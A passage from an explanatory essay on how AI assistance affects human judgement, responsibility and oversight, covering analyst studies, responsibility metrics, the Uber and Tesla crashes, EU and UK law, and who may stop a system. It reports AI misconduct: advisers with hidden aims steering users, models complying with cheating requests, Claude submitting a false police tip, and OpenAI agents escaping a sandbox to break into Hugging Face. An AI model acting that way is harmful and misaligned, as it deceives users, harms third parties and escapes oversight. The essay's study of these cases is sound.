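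The agent could still influence the recommendation through the four earlier choices. The cooperative's board wanted a productivity gain of roughly 3% to 4%. Suppose the advice raised the crop per hectare by 6% but raised the farms' costs by 5%. An analyst who measured the crop per hectare would recommend extending the service. One who measured the crop per dollar would find a gain of only about 1% and recommend ending it. In an exploratory analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues could predict 82% of the recommendations just from which sides the agent had favoured in the earlier choices. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time.

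In the farming study, how the analysis was done largely determined the final decision, so an analyst could make that decision herself and still find that it followed from choices she had hardly considered. This complicates the division of labor that Anthropic found in separate research on Claude Code, where people decide what to build and the agent decides how to build it. That research also found that experts in a subject succeed more often and recover more easily from errors.

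### Whose recommendation was it?

After the task, 52% of the analysts rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. They remembered most of their decisions accurately. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

Most of these analysts would apparently have agreed with the opposite argument if the coin had landed the other way. Their decisions therefore often didn't reflect much judgement of their own, even though they had full authority to choose and a different choice would have changed the report. Repeating an argument doesn't by itself prove a lack of judgement, because people get most of their reasons from teachers, books and colleagues, and someone who understands a good argument and agrees with it is exercising her judgement.

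The trial has several weaknesses. Herdağdelen and colleagues registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. The agent had instructions to favour one side, whereas an ordinary agent might describe both. The analysts knew the methods but not farming, and nearly a third had at most two years of professional experience in analysis. The cooperative was fictional, so a bad recommendation would hurt nobody. A confident human colleague who spoke first might also have had a large influence. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people's estimates stay close to the first number they hear.

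*AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that neither research experience, education nor self-rated skill reliably reduced the agent's influence. This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding by Ma and colleagues that experts scrutinise agents more closely. Expertise can help someone spot an invalid solution, but both options in the farming study were valid.

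The agent also seems to have improved the work. IT之家 reports that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in their methods or code, compared with 6% of those done with it, and that the median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 with it. The researchers didn't randomly assign people to work with or without AI, so other differences between the groups may have exaggerated the benefit. Even if the real benefit is half as large, the cooperative would probably prefer a sound analysis shaped by an agent's preferences to a flawed one that the analyst designed herself.

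The agent in this study was honest, but the blog post *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) describes an experiment in which some AI advisers were not. Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues asked 233 people to rate their options in everyday situations, such as buying a fitness tracker or dealing with criticism at work, before and after consulting an AI adviser. Some advisers had a hidden aim of promoting an option that the researchers had designed to be worse. These advisers raised the odds that a participant would prefer a worse option by roughly five to eight times. In the financial scenarios, 87% of participants who got the basic version of the adviser with a hidden aim still called it helpful, as did 79% of those who got a version with added persuasion tactics, compared with 97.5% for the neutral adviser.

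These advisers only talked, so Karnofsky's display-only rule would have permitted all of them. The participants made the final choice themselves, and most had no complaint about the help they received.

When Herdağdelen and colleagues ran the agent without assigning it any preferences, it still favoured particular options, picking the same five in 91% of runs, KIberblick reports. Suppose a government asks five separate teams to evaluate a programme, and all of them use this agent. If each team follows it 86% of the time, all five will agree on a given choice about 47% of the time. If the teams had chosen independently between two equally attractive options, they would all have agreed only about 6% of the time. The government might reasonably take that agreement as strong evidence if it didn't realise that all five teams had used the same agent.

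## Do people still feel and act responsible when a machine does the work?

In the farming study, about half of the analysts considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's, although coin flips had decided much of the analysis behind it. So people can feel responsible for a result without having contributed much to it. They can also contribute a lot without feeling responsible. Neither feeling responsible nor contributing guarantees that they behave well.

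### A score for a person's contribution

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to measure causal responsibility. Suppose an outsider knows everything the machine did. The better she can predict the outcome from that alone, the less the person working with the machine added. The formula is:

responsibility = *H*(*Z* | *Y*) ÷ *H*(*Z*)

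*Z* is the outcome and *Y* is what the machine did. *H* is entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. For an event with two possible results that have probabilities *p* and 1 − *p*, entropy equals −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*). This is 1 for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certainty. *H*(*Z* | *Y*) is the uncertainty that remains about the outcome once the outsider knows what the machine did.

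Suppose the bank's AI recommends approving half of all loan applications, and the loan officer follows its recommendation 86% of the time, whichever way it goes. She then also approves half, so the total uncertainty is 1. The uncertainty that remains is:

−0.86 log₂ 0.86 − 0.14 log₂ 0.14 = 0.187 + 0.397 ≈ 0.58

Her share of the responsibility is therefore 0.58 ÷ 1, or 0.58.

| How often she follows the AI | Her share |
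|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 86% | 0.58 |
| 97% | 0.19 |
| 100% | 0 |

This share differs from the fraction of decisions she makes. If an officer copied the AI in 72% of cases and ignored it in the other 28%, she would agree with it by chance in half of that 28%. She would therefore follow it 86% of the time and score 0.58, while deciding only 28% of the cases. The analysts in the farming study also followed their agent 86% of the time, so they would get about the same score for each choice, even though the agent's side determined about 72% of those choices.

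### Influence without judgement

An officer who ignored the AI and tossed a coin for each applicant would have a share of 1. She would have a great deal of influence over who gets a loan but would exercise no judgement. A bank could therefore score highly on this measure even if its staff decided at random.

A careful officer can also get a low score. Suppose she never looks at the AI's recommendation, she and the AI are each right about 90% of applications, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will agree 82% of the time, which gives her a share of only 0.68, though she made every decision herself. If both were always right, her share would be zero. The formula gives the same score whether a person copies the machine or reaches the same answers independently, because it measures how much of her decisions can't be predicted from the machine's answers.

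A human reviewer proposed as a safeguard may have little effect when the machine is much better at the task. Douer and Meyer calculated the share of responsibility held by an ideal operator of an autonomous weapon, who combines her own information with the machine's as well as anyone could and can override it at any time. If the machine is more than twice as good as she is at telling targets from everything else, her share falls below 20%. If it is more than three times as good, her share is close to zero, and she would have almost no effect on the outcome despite her full authority over the machine.

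In their model, it makes no difference whether the weapon waits for the operator's approval or fires unless she stops it, because an ideal operator would reach the same decision either way. This would surprise anyone who thinks an approval step keeps a person in charge, but the model leaves out time. A real operator might need 30 seconds to object, and a weapon that waits for approval would give her that time.

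The score is also an average over many decisions. It can't settle how much the operator contributed to one particular strike.

### Do people know how much they contribute?

In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) compared the model with real behaviour by asking 60 students to act as quality inspectors in an imaginary factory. The students accepted or rejected items shown as rectangles on a screen, knowing that defective items tended to be longer. A red or green light showed how an automatic system had classified each item. Intact and defective items differed clearly in length for half of the students and were hard to tell apart for the other half. Every student worked with both a good system and a poor one.

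| Student's task | System | Ideal share | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Poor (69% right) | 69% | 77% |
| Hard | Good (87% right) | 12% | 46% |
| Easy | Poor (69% right) | 87% | 85% |
| Easy | Good (87% right) | 47% | 60% |

The ideal share of responsibility is what someone would have if they made the best use of both sources of information. Most students came fairly close to it, except those with the hard task and the good system, who kept 46% when 12% would have been best. They overestimated their own ability and would have done better by copying the light every time, so a larger share of responsibility can mean worse decisions.

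In a second experiment, 30 students did the hard task with a system that was just as good at telling the items apart but far more cautious. It caught nearly every defective item but wrongly flagged 65% of the intact ones. The students' share rose from 43%, with a system that weighed the two kinds of mistake as they did, to 85%. The model had predicted a large rise. People have more reason to use their own judgement when a machine's priorities differ from theirs, even if the machine is more accurate.

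The students also rated how much they had relied on each system and whether they could have done as well without it. Across the six combinations of student and system in the two experiments, the average ratings correlated strongly with the actual shares (0.94). So these students had a good sense of their own contribution, at least on average.

They had help that most workers lack, because the screen showed them after every item whether they had been right. A loan officer may wait years to learn whether a decision was right, if she ever does. The analysts in the farming study also lacked this feedback, which may be why their sense of ownership was a poorer guide.

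These ratings measure contribution rather than feeling answerable. A closer measure was a question about whether a person using the system "remains responsible for the classification process". On a scale from 1 to 7, students in the first experiment gave an average of 5.9 for the poor system and between 4.3 and 5.0 for the good one. They thought a better machine reduced the human's responsibility but didn't remove it.

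### Measuring the feeling of control

Psychologists use the term "sense of agency" for the experience of controlling one's actions and, through them, events. According to *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, this experience is linked to feelings of responsibility and regret, and some researchers think losing it is one reason people struggle to take over when automation fails.

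Researchers can ask people how much control they felt, but people may report what they think they ought to have felt. A less direct method measures how people perceive time. People who press a button and then hear a tone tend to perceive the gap between the two as shorter than if something else had moved their finger. This effect is called intentional binding, and many researchers have treated a shorter perceived gap as a sign of a stronger sense of agency.

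Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, used the method in a flight simulator. Thirteen people from a French aerospace laboratory, none of them expert at controlling aircraft, watched a plane follow its route until another aircraft got in the way. In the least automated of four settings, participants chose a new heading, dialled it in and pressed a button to engage it. In the second, the computer chose the heading and participants did the rest. In the third, the computer also dialled in the heading, so participants only pressed the button. In the fourth, the computer did everything. After a delay, a message showed whether the plane had avoided the conflict, and participants estimated the length of the delay.

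When the computer did more, the delay seemed longer to participants and they gave lower ratings for how much they had caused the manoeuvre. The two measures were closely correlated.

The fully automatic setting isn't a fair comparison, because participants had no button to press and judged the delay from a green light instead. The other three settings all ended with the same button press, and people felt less in control when the computer had made the choice beforehand, even though nothing happened until they pressed it. The loan officer is in much the same position in her second job, where the AI decides and she clicks "approve".

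The timing method has since drawn heavy criticism. *Understanding the Past, Predicting the Future* reports that people also perceive a shorter gap when a mechanical device causes the effect. In *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action* (2019), Keisuke Suzuki, Warrick Roseboom and colleagues used virtual reality to present matching events with and without an intentional action, and found that the perceived gap shrank by the same amount. On this view, people perceive two events as closer together whenever they believe one caused the other, whether or not they acted themselves.

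A review, *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception*, adds that where experiments did find an effect of intention, it was rather small. But the question isn't settled, because *Implicit and explicit sense of agency in individuals with obsessive-compulsive tendencies* cites a substantial body of research in which the effect appeared only after voluntary actions.

If the critics are right, the longer delays in the flight simulator don't tell us much about how the participants felt. Their direct ratings, which don't depend on the timing method, also fell, but the participants were accurately reporting that they had done less.

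The evidence so far suggests that interacting with AI makes people feel less responsible even for moral decisions, though they might be expected to feel answerable for those however much help they had. In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions* (2025), people reported less responsibility when they interacted with either of two AIs. But the timing measure suggested a stronger sense of agency in morally challenging situations, which is another reason not to treat the two measures as interchangeable.

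### Cheating through a machine

A weaker feeling of responsibility matters most if people behave worse as a result. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested this with a task used in hundreds of studies. A participant rolls a die in private and reports the number, earning one US cent for a 1, two cents for a 2, and so on. Over ten rolls, an honest person earns 35 cents on average, while someone who reports a 6 every time earns 60.

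The researchers randomly assigned 597 people either to report their own rolls or to have a machine report them. Those who used a machine instructed it in one of three ways. Some wrote an explicit rule for each number, such as "if the roll is 2, report 6". Some chose whether to train the machine on example reports that were honest, slightly inflated or all sixes. The rest turned a dial with seven settings, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

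| Who reported, and how | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| The participant | 95% |
| A machine following explicit rules | About 75% |
| A machine trained on chosen examples | About 50% |
| A machine given a goal on the dial | About 15% |

Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by plausible deniability. Someone who turns a dial towards profit can get the same money as someone who writes "report 6", but without explicitly telling the machine to lie, so she may find it easier to go on thinking of herself as honest. This doesn't explain everything, because honesty also fell among people who wrote explicit rules, which the researchers hadn't expected.

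The 15% figure probably exaggerates the problem. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so people who turned it at random would have been "honest" 14% of the time. A participant who stopped one notch short of full accuracy counted as a partial cheat. The ranking of the methods is more trustworthy than the exact percentages, because the main findings held when the researchers compared the reported numbers instead of these categories. A second study, of 801 people who could choose whether to delegate, found much the same.

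These results cast some doubt on the idea that people stay responsible as long as they set the aims. Participants behaved worst when they set only the goal and left the method to the machine. The machine would count as Tool AI under most definitions, because it had one small, bounded task and a person chose its goal.

Karnofsky's display-only rule might help. If the machine could only suggest ten numbers, participants would have to submit any false ones themselves, and very few people lied when they did their own reporting. But the researchers didn't test that arrangement, and people might find it easier to submit a lie that a machine suggested than to invent one.

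### An assistant that doesn't refuse

A dishonest request does no harm if the recipient refuses. In another study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both human and machine agents, and the researchers gave these instructions to 975 people and several language models. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating. The writers showed no clear tendency to request more cheating from machines than from people.

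Köbis and colleagues report that the AI models complied with requests to cheat more often than the human assistants did. Across the dice task and a second task about tax, the human assistants, who earned more if they complied, carried out roughly 25% to 40% of the requests for complete cheating. The models carried out about 95% of such requests in the dice task and about 60% in the tax task, where the unpaid tax would have gone to the Red Cross.

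The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, which are now old, so the percentages may not apply to current systems. Developers could also make their models less likely to comply with dishonest instructions. A general reminder about honesty helped somewhat, but adding an explicit ban on misreporting dice rolls to the user's instructions worked best. That isn't very practical, because someone would have to write a separate ban for every kind of dishonesty, and a user who wants to cheat won't write one.

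A human assistant might refuse to help someone cheat, just as soldiers might disobey a president. Replacing human assistants with AI could therefore increase cheating by removing people who would have refused, even if it made nobody more dishonest.

### Do people hand responsibility over, or take on more?

Some people seem to use AI to avoid feeling selfish. In the experiment described in *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI*, participants decided how much money to give someone else and could involve an AI. Those who involved it gave significantly less. Generous people were more likely to involve it, perhaps because keeping the money would otherwise have bothered them more. But participants chose whether to use the AI, so some may have already decided to give less.

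People also did this before AI. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes an earlier experiment in which people who could choose a human agent to share out money tended to pick whoever would give away the least. In the paper's own experiment, though, delegating to artificial agents made people more cooperative in a game where a group must contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. One possible reason is that everyone in that game gains if the group succeeds, whereas in the dice task the only way to gain from delegating was to cheat.

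Many people would also rather not delegate at all. After trying the dice or tax task themselves and delegating it to both people and machines, 74% of participants in Köbis and colleagues' studies said they would prefer to do it themselves in future, including most of those who had cheated. The researchers suggest that doing the task oneself be the default. That would take people little extra time if the task lasts a minute, but a lot if it lasts a week.

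Working with AI can increase the responsibility that people assign to a human. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports four studies comparing people who work with an AI to people who work with another person. In one study, 602 participants considered a case about bank loans. When the case involved serious wrongdoing, such as falsified documents or irresponsible lending, they rated the human's responsibility at about 66 out of 100 if her teammate was an AI and about 51 if her teammate was human. The researchers attribute the difference to how much autonomy people think each teammate has. The pattern held whether participants judged themselves or someone else.

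This can be consistent with the finding that people feel less responsible when they use AI, because the studies made different comparisons. Douer and Meyer's study compared a good machine with a poor one, and Berberian's compared more automation with less. The loan study compared an AI with a human colleague, who can take part of the blame. If an AI drafts a refusal, the loan officer might therefore feel less responsible than if she had decided alone, but more responsible than if a colleague had drafted it.

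Neither feeling may match what she contributed. If she approves nearly everything the AI recommends, she does little to cause a wrongful refusal, but other people could still hold her more responsible for it than if she had worked with her colleague instead of the AI.

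## Who is held responsible when an automated system causes harm?

If a bank's AI wrongly refuses a loan and a loan officer approves the refusal, the applicant may blame the officer, however little she contributed to the decision and whether or not she feels responsible. A court or regulator then has to decide who should answer for the refusal, and it could choose the wrong person or nobody.

### Nobody to blame, or the wrong person

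In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" created by machines that learn. People normally hold a manufacturer responsible for a machine's defects and an operator responsible for misusing it, because each could have known what the machine would do and prevented the harm. But a machine that learns can behave in ways its makers couldn't predict, and its operator usually understands it even less. Matthias concluded that society must either do without such machines or accept some harms for which nobody can fairly be held responsible.

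AI agents increase the number of people who may be responsible for a harm. Krook (2026) points out in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* that an agent's actions can depend on its developer's instructions, its user's request, other agents and whatever it reads online. Each person involved can truthfully say that they didn't intend the result.

The gap is easier to close for compensation than for blame. In many countries, a dog's owner must pay for a bite she had no reason to expect, and an employer must pay for an employee's mistakes. A legislature could similarly make the bank pay for every wrongful refusal. That would compensate the applicant, but it wouldn't make anyone at the bank deserve punishment for a mistake nobody could have foreseen.

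In 2019, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named the opposite failure a "moral crumple zone". The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Many accounts stressed the operators' errors, but a light on their control panel had misled them. It showed only that the system had sent a valve the signal to close, but the valve had stuck open.

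Both failures can happen in the same case. Even when nobody fully controlled a machine, people want someone to answer for what it did, and the operator is usually the easiest person to find.

### Two conditions for meaningful human control

Campaigners against autonomous weapons had demanded "meaningful human control" for years without agreeing on what it meant. In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for it.

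The first, "tracking", is that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts. Suppose the bank's policy is not to refuse anyone just because illness interrupted her earnings. An AI that treats every six-month gap in income as a bad sign fails to track that policy, because it will refuse people who have recovered from cancer.

The second, "tracing", is that the system's actions lead back to at least one designer or user who understands what the system can do and knows that others may rightly hold her responsible for it.

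| The loan officer's job | Do decisions track the illness policy? | Does a refusal trace to her? |
|---|---|---|
| She decides, using a risk score | Yes, if she notices what the score leaves out | Yes |
| She clicks "approve" on every decision | Only if she has time to read the file, or the AI handles illness correctly | Only if she understands how the AI goes wrong |
| She sees only the exceptions | Only if the AI handles illness correctly | Not for the cases she never sees |

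In her third job, a refusal might still trace to someone else. But suppose a data analyst knows that the AI mishandles illness and thinks lending policy is not his responsibility, while the manager who answers for lending doesn't know about the problem. Then no one person both understands the system and accepts responsibility for it, so nobody meets the tracing condition. The bank could fix this before anyone is harmed by making sure the manager learns what the analyst knows.

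The bank could also meet both conditions without a loan officer, if the AI handled illness correctly and a well-informed executive answered for it. This standard therefore permits much more automation than Karnofsky's rule that a tool may only display its answers. It is also vague about how much the executive must understand and whose reasons should take priority when the bank's interest in profit conflicts with the applicant's interest in a fair hearing.

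### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was behind the wheel to take over if something went wrong.

The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* reports that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was roughly 110 metres away, but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had designed the system not to brake in an emergency and relied on Vasquez to brake. Vasquez was looking down until about one second before the impact.

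Vasquez was the only person prosecuted. Authorities said she had been streaming a television show on her phone, while her lawyers said she was looking at a work messaging program on another phone. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide, and she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). WAMC (2019) reported that a county prosecutor had found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, and Meyer (2019) reported that the company settled with Herzberg's family.

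The NTSB also named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause of the crash, but it listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, weak oversight of its drivers and failure to deal with their complacency as contributing causes. Fortune (2019) reported that, less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut safety drivers from two per car to one.

A prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez "had one job and one job only", which was to watch the road. That was true, but Bainbridge had warned that people do this kind of job badly, and the car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes.

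Vasquez only partly fits Elish's description. She had a brake and a steering wheel, and might well have avoided the crash if she had been watching, so she deserves some of the blame. But the people who removed the second driver, and those who left emergency braking to a person, also contributed to the death, and none of them faced charges.

Matthias's responsibility gap doesn't fit this case well either. Investigators could find fault even if nobody could have predicted exactly how the software would misread a woman pushing a bicycle, because Uber knew its software was still in development and had made one person the main safeguard against the software's mistakes.

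### The Autopilot verdict

A criminal court has to decide whether each defendant is guilty. Juries in many American civil cases can instead divide fault by percentage, as one did in *Benavides v. Tesla*.

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. Autopilot can steer and control the car's speed, but the driver must keep watching the road. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

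In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found McGee, the driver, 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. The Indiana Lawyer's *Tesla found partially liable for fatal 2019 crash* reports that the compensation came to $129 million, so Tesla's share was about $43 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing the amount Tesla owed to $243 million. Although McGee bore most of the fault, he owed nothing under the verdict because he had already settled with the victims and wasn't a defendant.

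The plaintiffs argued that the car should also have had software to prevent drivers from using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane.

The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) supports Tesla's appeal of the verdict. According to the brief, McGee was pressing the accelerator and had overridden the car's safety features, and no car in 2019 would have prevented the crash. It warns that a car that brakes for objects beside the road may also brake when nothing is there and cause a rear-end collision. It also argues that companies will stop adding safety technology if each new feature exposes them to lawsuits for not adding more.

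The argument about braking is serious. The brief's claim that the other two features were too unusual to expect is less convincing, because General Motors had sold a system with both since 2017. Few other cars had them, though, and McGee could still have dropped his phone while driving a car without driver assistance.

In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, finding that the evidence "more than supported" it (Stempel, 2026). Tesla appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the case as pending in a federal appeals court.

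One verdict doesn't establish how courts will decide later cases. Tesla had won two earlier trials over Autopilot in California (Insurance Journal, 2025). In September 2026 it settled a case about a driver who died when his Tesla hit a parked fire truck. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial* that the judge had allowed the plaintiffs to argue that the name "Autopilot" was misleading. The terms are confidential, so the public can't learn how the two sides divided responsibility.

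### A false tip to the police

Vasquez and McGee were both in the driver's seat, but on 18 July 2026 a system caused trouble with no one in a comparable role. Anthropic had told its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports that one page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and that Claude filled out a form saying it might have information about a killing.

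The tip was marked as spam. According to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026), Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, almost 12 weeks after Claude sent the tip. The police called the delay "unacceptable". In a statement quoted in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), they pointed out that such cases involve "real victims, grieving families".

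Making a false report is usually a crime only if the person making it knows it's false. As far as anyone has reported, no human knew about the false murder tip when Claude sent it, so there may be nobody to convict. But Anthropic can still be held responsible, because it trained the model, set the task and gave it access to live websites. The company may not have been able to predict that particular tip, but it could have predicted that an agent trying things out on random websites would eventually submit something it shouldn't. Anthropic has since suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

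Responsibility would be harder to assign if a customer had set the task, because she could say she never asked for a false report, and Anthropic could say it never chose the website.

### Oversight in Europe, immunity in Britain

The European Union's AI Act tries to put someone in a position to prevent the harm. Under Article 14, providers must enable the people overseeing a high-risk system to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. Another article requires the organisation using the system to give this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The EU has postponed these duties, so the bank has until 2 December 2027 to comply, and makers of AI built into products that already have their own safety rules have until 2 August 2028.

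These rules resemble the tracing condition because they require a person who understands the system and can act. But people who know about automation bias can still be subject to it, and the bank could satisfy the wording by appointing the loan officer while leaving her no time to read the files. McClune (2026) complains in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop* that nobody says exactly who this person is or how to enforce the requirement. Article 14 also doesn't settle who pays or takes the blame when the overseer misses something.

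Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company responsible for how a car drives itself if the government has authorised the car as able to do so safely without anyone monitoring it. While the car drives itself, prosecutors generally can't charge the person in the driver's seat, called the "user-in-charge", with offences such as speeding or dangerous driving. The user-in-charge must still take over if the car gives proper warning, and remains responsible for things like insurance. Regulators can fine the company or withdraw the authorisation, and under an earlier law the car's insurer compensates anyone the car injures. In 2025, the government said it planned to bring the whole system into operation in the second half of 2027.

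This arrangement largely prevents a crumple zone, because the company can't blame the person in the seat for a mistake the car made. It also fits the Pro-Human AI Declaration's opposition to liability shields. But it wouldn't have helped McGee. Autopilot needs a driver who watches the road, so it wouldn't qualify as self-driving, and he would still have been responsible for the driving. The Act's immunity doesn't cover people who supervise automation that works nearly all the time, even though they are the most exposed to unfair blame.

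The Act also makes responsibility clear by no longer treating the car as a tool. The user-in-charge is free from blame because she no longer drives. If lending worked the same way, the bank would answer for every automated refusal and the loan officer would have nothing to decide.

### Can an overseer make things worse?

In 2022, the legal and technology scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that require human oversight of algorithms used by governments. He argued that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them, and the experiments on automation bias support this. He also argued that the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed systems.

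Suppose loan officers working alone wrongly refuse 5% of good applicants, and a new AI would wrongly refuse 10%. A regulator would probably reject the AI. The bank then promises that a person will review every refusal, and the regulator approves. If the reviewer catches a fifth of the mistakes, the AI and the reviewer still wrongly refuse 8%. The applicants are worse off than before, and the bank can blame the reviewer for the mistakes she missed.

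Green would require a government agency to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and to provide evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the plan, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval. In the example, the bank would have to test its reviewers before promising that they would catch mistakes.

This is a strong argument against treating oversight as proof of safety, but it doesn't show that a named overseer is useless. An applicant who was wrongly refused needs someone with the power to review and change the decision. An official who must sign an order can also refuse to sign it. She can correct a refusal or withhold her signature even if she is bad at spotting rare errors in a pile of files.

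Schmitz and Bryson argue that introducing AI need not leave nobody responsible. If responsibility disappears, they say, it is because people designed the institution or the software in a way that allowed it, and they want such designs to count as plainly negligent. They call for clear and just lines of human accountability, which in a democracy should lead up to elected officials. They also want people whose work AI assists to be able to verify that the AI is working correctly, and their framework makes this a requirement.

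It therefore matters a great deal whom the bank names as responsible. If it names the loan officer, it may only be choosing someone to take the blame. An executive who decided to buy the AI, set the staffing levels and can withdraw the system has much more control than the officer over how many mistakes get through. British financial regulators already take this approach to banking in general, by requiring banks to identify senior managers who answer for particular parts of the business. Someone more junior would still need to reopen the applicant's case, but wouldn't have to take the blame for the whole system.

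### Who may stop the system?

Suppose the loan officer notices that a software update has made the AI refuse every self-employed applicant. She can overturn the refusals that reach her, but she may not be allowed to turn the AI off, and her manager may want proof before turning it off.

Perez (2026) argues in *The Law of Stop* that lawmakers have concentrated on providing an off-switch and neglected the rules for using it. He asks whether anyone can technically stop the system, who has the authority to do so, what evidence is enough to justify stopping it, and whose knowledge counts. The AI Act requires organisations to suspend a high-risk system if they have reason to think it poses certain risks, but according to Perez it does not specify who may order the suspension, on what evidence, or when the system may start again. Only seven of the 40 laws, policies and other instruments he surveyed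 contained binding requirements about stopping a system.

Providing a stop button doesn't ensure that someone will press it, even when anyone may. In February 2026, a man became trapped at the bottom of an escalator in Somerville, Massachusetts. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later.

Perez also examined 1,213 reported incidents of harm involving AI and found that in about 80% of them nobody stopped the system. Where someone might have, the obstacle depended on the type of harm. With fraud, deepfakes or biased risk scores, people usually had some practical way to intervene but no clear authority to use it. With vehicles, robots and agents, they more often lacked the technical means. Two language models classified the incidents, which came from a public database, so the 80% is a poor estimate of how often people fail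 to stop harmful AI in general. The difference between the two groups is more informative. It suggests that a better off-switch wouldn't help the bank if nobody had permission to use it.

The people able to stop an AI agent may not know whose it is. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the computers of the AI company Hugging Face. Hugging Face detected and stopped them without knowing where they came from, and OpenAI took four days to trace the attack to its own agents. Unlike a train or an escalator, an agent may also work around an attempt to halt it.

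Perez therefore wants a legal duty to maintain several places where people can stop an agent, and a public authority with emergency powers to cut off the infrastructure the agent runs on. Investigators would have a right to the evidence, and backup measures would limit the damage if a stop failed. These duties would make it easier to hold someone responsible. A company might truthfully say that it couldn't predict what its agent would do, but that wouldn't excuse having no way to stop it. The public authority's powers would need limits, since a mistaken shutdown could cut off a hospital or a payment system.

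### Agents that hire people

Even when an AI can only converse, it can be unclear who is to blame for harm. Krook describes the case of Jaswant Singh Chail, who told a companion chatbot in 2021 that he planned to assassinate the Queen. The chatbot called this "very wise" and assured him that he could do it. Krook thinks a person who encouraged Chail this way would probably have been guilty as an accessory. The court convicted Chail, but the judge didn't decide whether the AI was culpable and didn't focus on the company that provided it.

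An agent with a budget can also pay people to act for it. The website RentAHuman lets AI agents advertise jobs for humans. One agent offered to pay someone to meet "my human David" outside a club in Barcelona with a cold Pepsi. Some users have called the site a scam, so it may do little real business, but agents could also hire people through ordinary freelance platforms.

Suppose a man asks an AI agent to get his laptop back from a former flatmate. The agent hires a courier, tells her that the flatmate has agreed, and gives her the code to the front door. She takes someone else's laptop by mistake. If a human organiser had knowingly lied to her to steal it, the law would treat him as the thief and her as his innocent instrument. Here, the man asked for something lawful, the courier believed she had permission, and the law doesn't regard the agent as a person who can be guilty. So perhaps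 nobody committed a crime, though the laptop's owner might still be able to sue someone.

Krook rejects punishing the AI itself as impractical. He would make it a crime to knowingly bypass an AI's safeguards and hold developers strictly liable for harm to the public and for systemic risks. He also proposes strict liability for users and hired workers where the risk is common knowledge.

Strict liability seems reasonable for the user. He chose to give an agent money and let it hire people, and the threat of liability would encourage him to check its plans. It is much harder to justify for the courier, who may see only one small part of the job and not know that her employer is an AI. She would be easy for the police to find, especially if the user was anonymous, so strict liability could turn her into another crumple zone. If platforms had to verify who is behind each agent, the police could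 also look for the user.

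## Can better design protect human agency where limits alone do not?

A law can hold the bank responsible for a wrongful refusal, and a limit on permissions can stop its AI from sending one without the loan officer. Neither helps her tell a good refusal from a bad one. Some researchers have tried to help her by changing what the AI shows her, when it shows it, and what she must do before she can click "approve". Others would rather build an AI that itself protects her agency.

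### High automation with high control

In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2020), a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, treats automation and human control as separate dimensions, so a design can be high on both. Engineers often assume that more automation means less control, an assumption he blames on Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale, where each step up gives the person less control.

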